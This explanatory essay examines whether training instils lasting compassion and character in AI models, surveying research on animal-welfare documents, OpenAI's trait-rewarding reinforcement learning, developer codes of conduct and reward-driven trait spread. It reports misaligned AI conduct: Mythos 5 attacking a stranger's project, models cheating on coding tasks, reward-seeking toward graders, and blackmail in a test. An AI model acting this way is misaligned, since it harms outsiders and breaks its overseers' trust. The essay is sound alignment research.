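Training on the documents gave the model a 36-point lead, but it lost 29 of those points over the first 2,500 ordinary training examples. No one was trying to make the model less compassionate, so the loss is a good reason to doubt that its compassion was firmly established.

The rest of the lead disappeared between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, because both models improved but the one trained on questions and answers improved more and caught up. Instruction tuning makes models better at answering questions, which seems to raise scores on this test. In a separate experiment, instruction tuning with no material on animals raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The test therefore measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

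There are also reasons to be cautious about the 76.8%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens (words or pieces of words) as the answers did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the tests, so it may have given higher marks to test answers that resembled its own writing. In one comparison, models trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7%, while those trained on documents by Grok-4-Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.3% and 38.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training material, but biased marking would produce the same result. They have not yet checked Gemini's marks against those of human experts.

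Training the model on documents about animals also seemed to increase its compassion towards people. The documents never mentioned humans, yet the model scored higher on 15 questions about compassion towards humans and related behaviour than one trained on documents about urban density. The difference was still statistically significant after later instruction tuning (p = .009). This is limited evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed amount of concern, so that more concern for animals leaves less for people. The test was short, and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Documents that describe AI systems as empathetic may also have taught the model how a kind assistant sounds.

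In another experiment, training a model on documents that attributed compassion to AI systems made it noticeably more compassionate than training it on documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The persona selection model would predict this, since only the first kind of document describes the character the model will play.

Tice and colleagues, whom Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite, found that the effects of documents about well-behaved AI systems did survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain why their own result differed, since they started from a finished assistant and Tice and colleagues started from base models. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment on AI identity also started from a base model, and training on example answers still greatly reduced the model's compassion. Reinforcement learning did not, so the type of later training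 may matter more than the order.

Another problem is that the documents presented concern for animals as advantageous, for example because it makes an organisation more efficient. A model could learn this and still run over a pig when going around it would use more fuel, as most models did in the simulated cornfield when their instructions left out morality. Models answer the 26 questions in writing, so their answers would not reveal this behaviour.

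### Rewarding good conduct

Developers also use character training to try to give assistants lasting traits, such as honesty or warmth. Little of this work comes with public measurements. A commenter on *a list of research directions in character training* notes that Maiya and colleagues had tested their method only on small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only on character traits rather than a full set of written principles.

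The OpenAI study is much larger. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual training material with conversations that called for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and "universalizable fairness". They covered 12 fields, such as law and education, and many involved conflicting interests. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations.

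The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams had built or that OpenAI already used. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on impossible programming tasks, which tempt models to cheat. Good conduct in one field spread to others, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

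The researchers also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So the gains came from what the grader rewarded, not from the topics of the conversations.

Most of the tests Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss are about deception, cheating and medical advice. The fairness score also improved, but on the same kind of conversations used in training. None of the results they highlight compares insiders with outsiders, and a model can become much more honest while still ranking an Italian patient above a German one.

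Their experiments on hostile prompts come closer to testing stability, because they measure how far a score falls when the framing changes. Across five health tests, telling the comparison model to play a bad medical adviser cut its average score from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of nearly two-thirds. The model trained on the traits still fell from 0.455 to 0.336, but that was a loss of only about a quarter. A prompt describing a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions.

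Harmful fine-tuning gave a similar result. These are the changes in score after training on bad medical advice:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

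Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects in the model trained on the traits. However, the other model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have the same protective effect.

Even so, this is the best evidence that training can change more than a model's answers to one kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues showed only that retraining can change a model's answers to forced-choice questions.

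### What developers say they want

The big developers also write down how their models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts OpenAI's training on rewarded scenarios with Anthropic's constitutional method, in which an AI system judges a model's answers against written principles.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude works for from everyone else, and asks Claude to keep caring about everyone else's wellbeing. For example, when Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also leaves open whether Claude itself has interests that matter morally.

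OpenAI comes closer to the idea of equal weight regardless of framing in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It tells models to apply the same standards to similar cases and not to treat people differently because of demographic details unless those details are legally and functionally relevant.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a newer set of rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft dates from September 2026, and the company plans to use it in developing models from 2027. In the draft, Microsoft puts people first and ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). That rule would have protected the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked.

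Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, is less willing than Anthropic to extend moral consideration to AI systems. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'*, reports his view that doing so would worsen users' delusions and dependence.

All of this describes what the companies intend. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so there is no effect to measure. Anthropic published its constitution six months before Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project, so a written principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI does test compliance with its Model Spec, and the score improved after the training on traits. But that overall score covers many rules, so it could rise even if the model became no fairer to outsiders.

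### How a trait spreads without a reward

Training can strengthen or weaken a trait that no grader is looking at. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed in 1970 to study evolution:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait across a model's answers, and ΔT is how much one training step changes it. For each answer, s is the amount of the trait it contains, and ω is its probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term covers changes in how much of the trait the same answer contains. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a rude answer is equally rude whichever version of the model wrote it.

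Suppose a model considers a stranger's interests in 40% of its answers. One training step makes each of those answers 1.15 times as likely and each of the others 0.9 times as likely. The new share is 0.40 × 1.15, or 46%. The covariance between considering the stranger and the change in likelihood is 0.46 − 0.40, or 0.06, which equals the 6-point rise. The rise is the same whatever made those answers score well. For example, the grader may have liked them for being thorough.

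Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that was learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The equation closely tracked this change. However, following hints was a good way for a model that is bad at arithmetic to earn the reward, so the behavior wasn't really irrelevant to it.

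Disregard for strangers might spread in the same way. If a model finishes hacking exercises more often when it ignores outsiders, rewarding it for finishing will make that disregard more common, even if every grader would condemn it. This is a guess, but it would fit what Järviniemi and colleagues suspect about Mythos 5's training.

The equation describes how a trait changes on average, but developers also need to know when the trait will carry over to new settings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, breaks the change in a trait down into the training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A model trained on a few kinds of task can learn a separate trick for each, but a model trained on hundreds gets little practice at any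 one trick and can practise a general strategy on all of them.

Varied training could teach a model to consider everyone affected in every setting, and the spread from health to other fields fits this. But it could also teach the model to work out what the grader rewards, which works in every setting too. The two strategies lead to the same behavior as long as graders reward consideration, and to different behavior once a grader rewards only the result. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

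The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

Traits can also pass from one model to the next. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, and they may remove answers that show undesirable traits. Engels and Nanda found that removing them often works surprisingly badly. Gemini had picked up a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Having a different model answer a small set of prompts removed the tendency, but dropping those prompts did not. Deletion worked much better on the partisan tweets, perhaps because the bias there was easy to see rather than spread thinly across answers that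 look harmless.

### A stable character or a default

Those who think training builds a character can point to the persona selection model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that models have high-level features that "characterize the writer more than the situation" and stay partly the same across settings. If regard for others is such a feature, strengthening it in one setting should strengthen it elsewhere. The best support for this comes from the OpenAI results on health and the animal documents that raised scores for compassion towards people.

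In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models in terms of patterns of computation that particular contexts can activate. On this view, a model might have one pattern for answering moral questions and another for getting past an obstacle, with no single character behind them, so training could strengthen the first without changing the second.

Which of these outcomes a developer gets may depend on the training. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that if one disposition earns rewards in every setting, training should produce a model that behaves the same way everywhere. If the settings reward conflicting behaviour and are easy to tell apart, the model should develop separate specialists and switch between them. If it can't tell them apart, it will keep shifting from one strategy to another.

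A model can easily tell chat from hacking exercises. A developer who rewards kindness in chat and only results in hacking exercises is therefore likely to get a model that behaves differently in each. Mythos 5 behaved much as this theory would predict when it described the attack as harmful and then carried it out. More kindness training in chat would do little to change this. The developer would need to reward regard for outsiders during the tasks themselves, including tasks that the model can't finish without harming someone.

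OpenAI's own data suggest that current models are some way from having a single character. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11. That is higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a model's score on one test is little help in predicting its score on another.

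Training seems to give a model a default regard for others that context can override. Good training can make that regard broader and harder to override, as when the model told to play a bad doctor lost a quarter of its score instead of two-thirds. But a quarter is still a large loss from a few lines of text, and the compassion learned from thousands of documents mostly faded during routine training unrelated to animals. A developer who adds compassion early and then trains for months on coding tasks can't assume any of it is left, and needs to test the finished model again.
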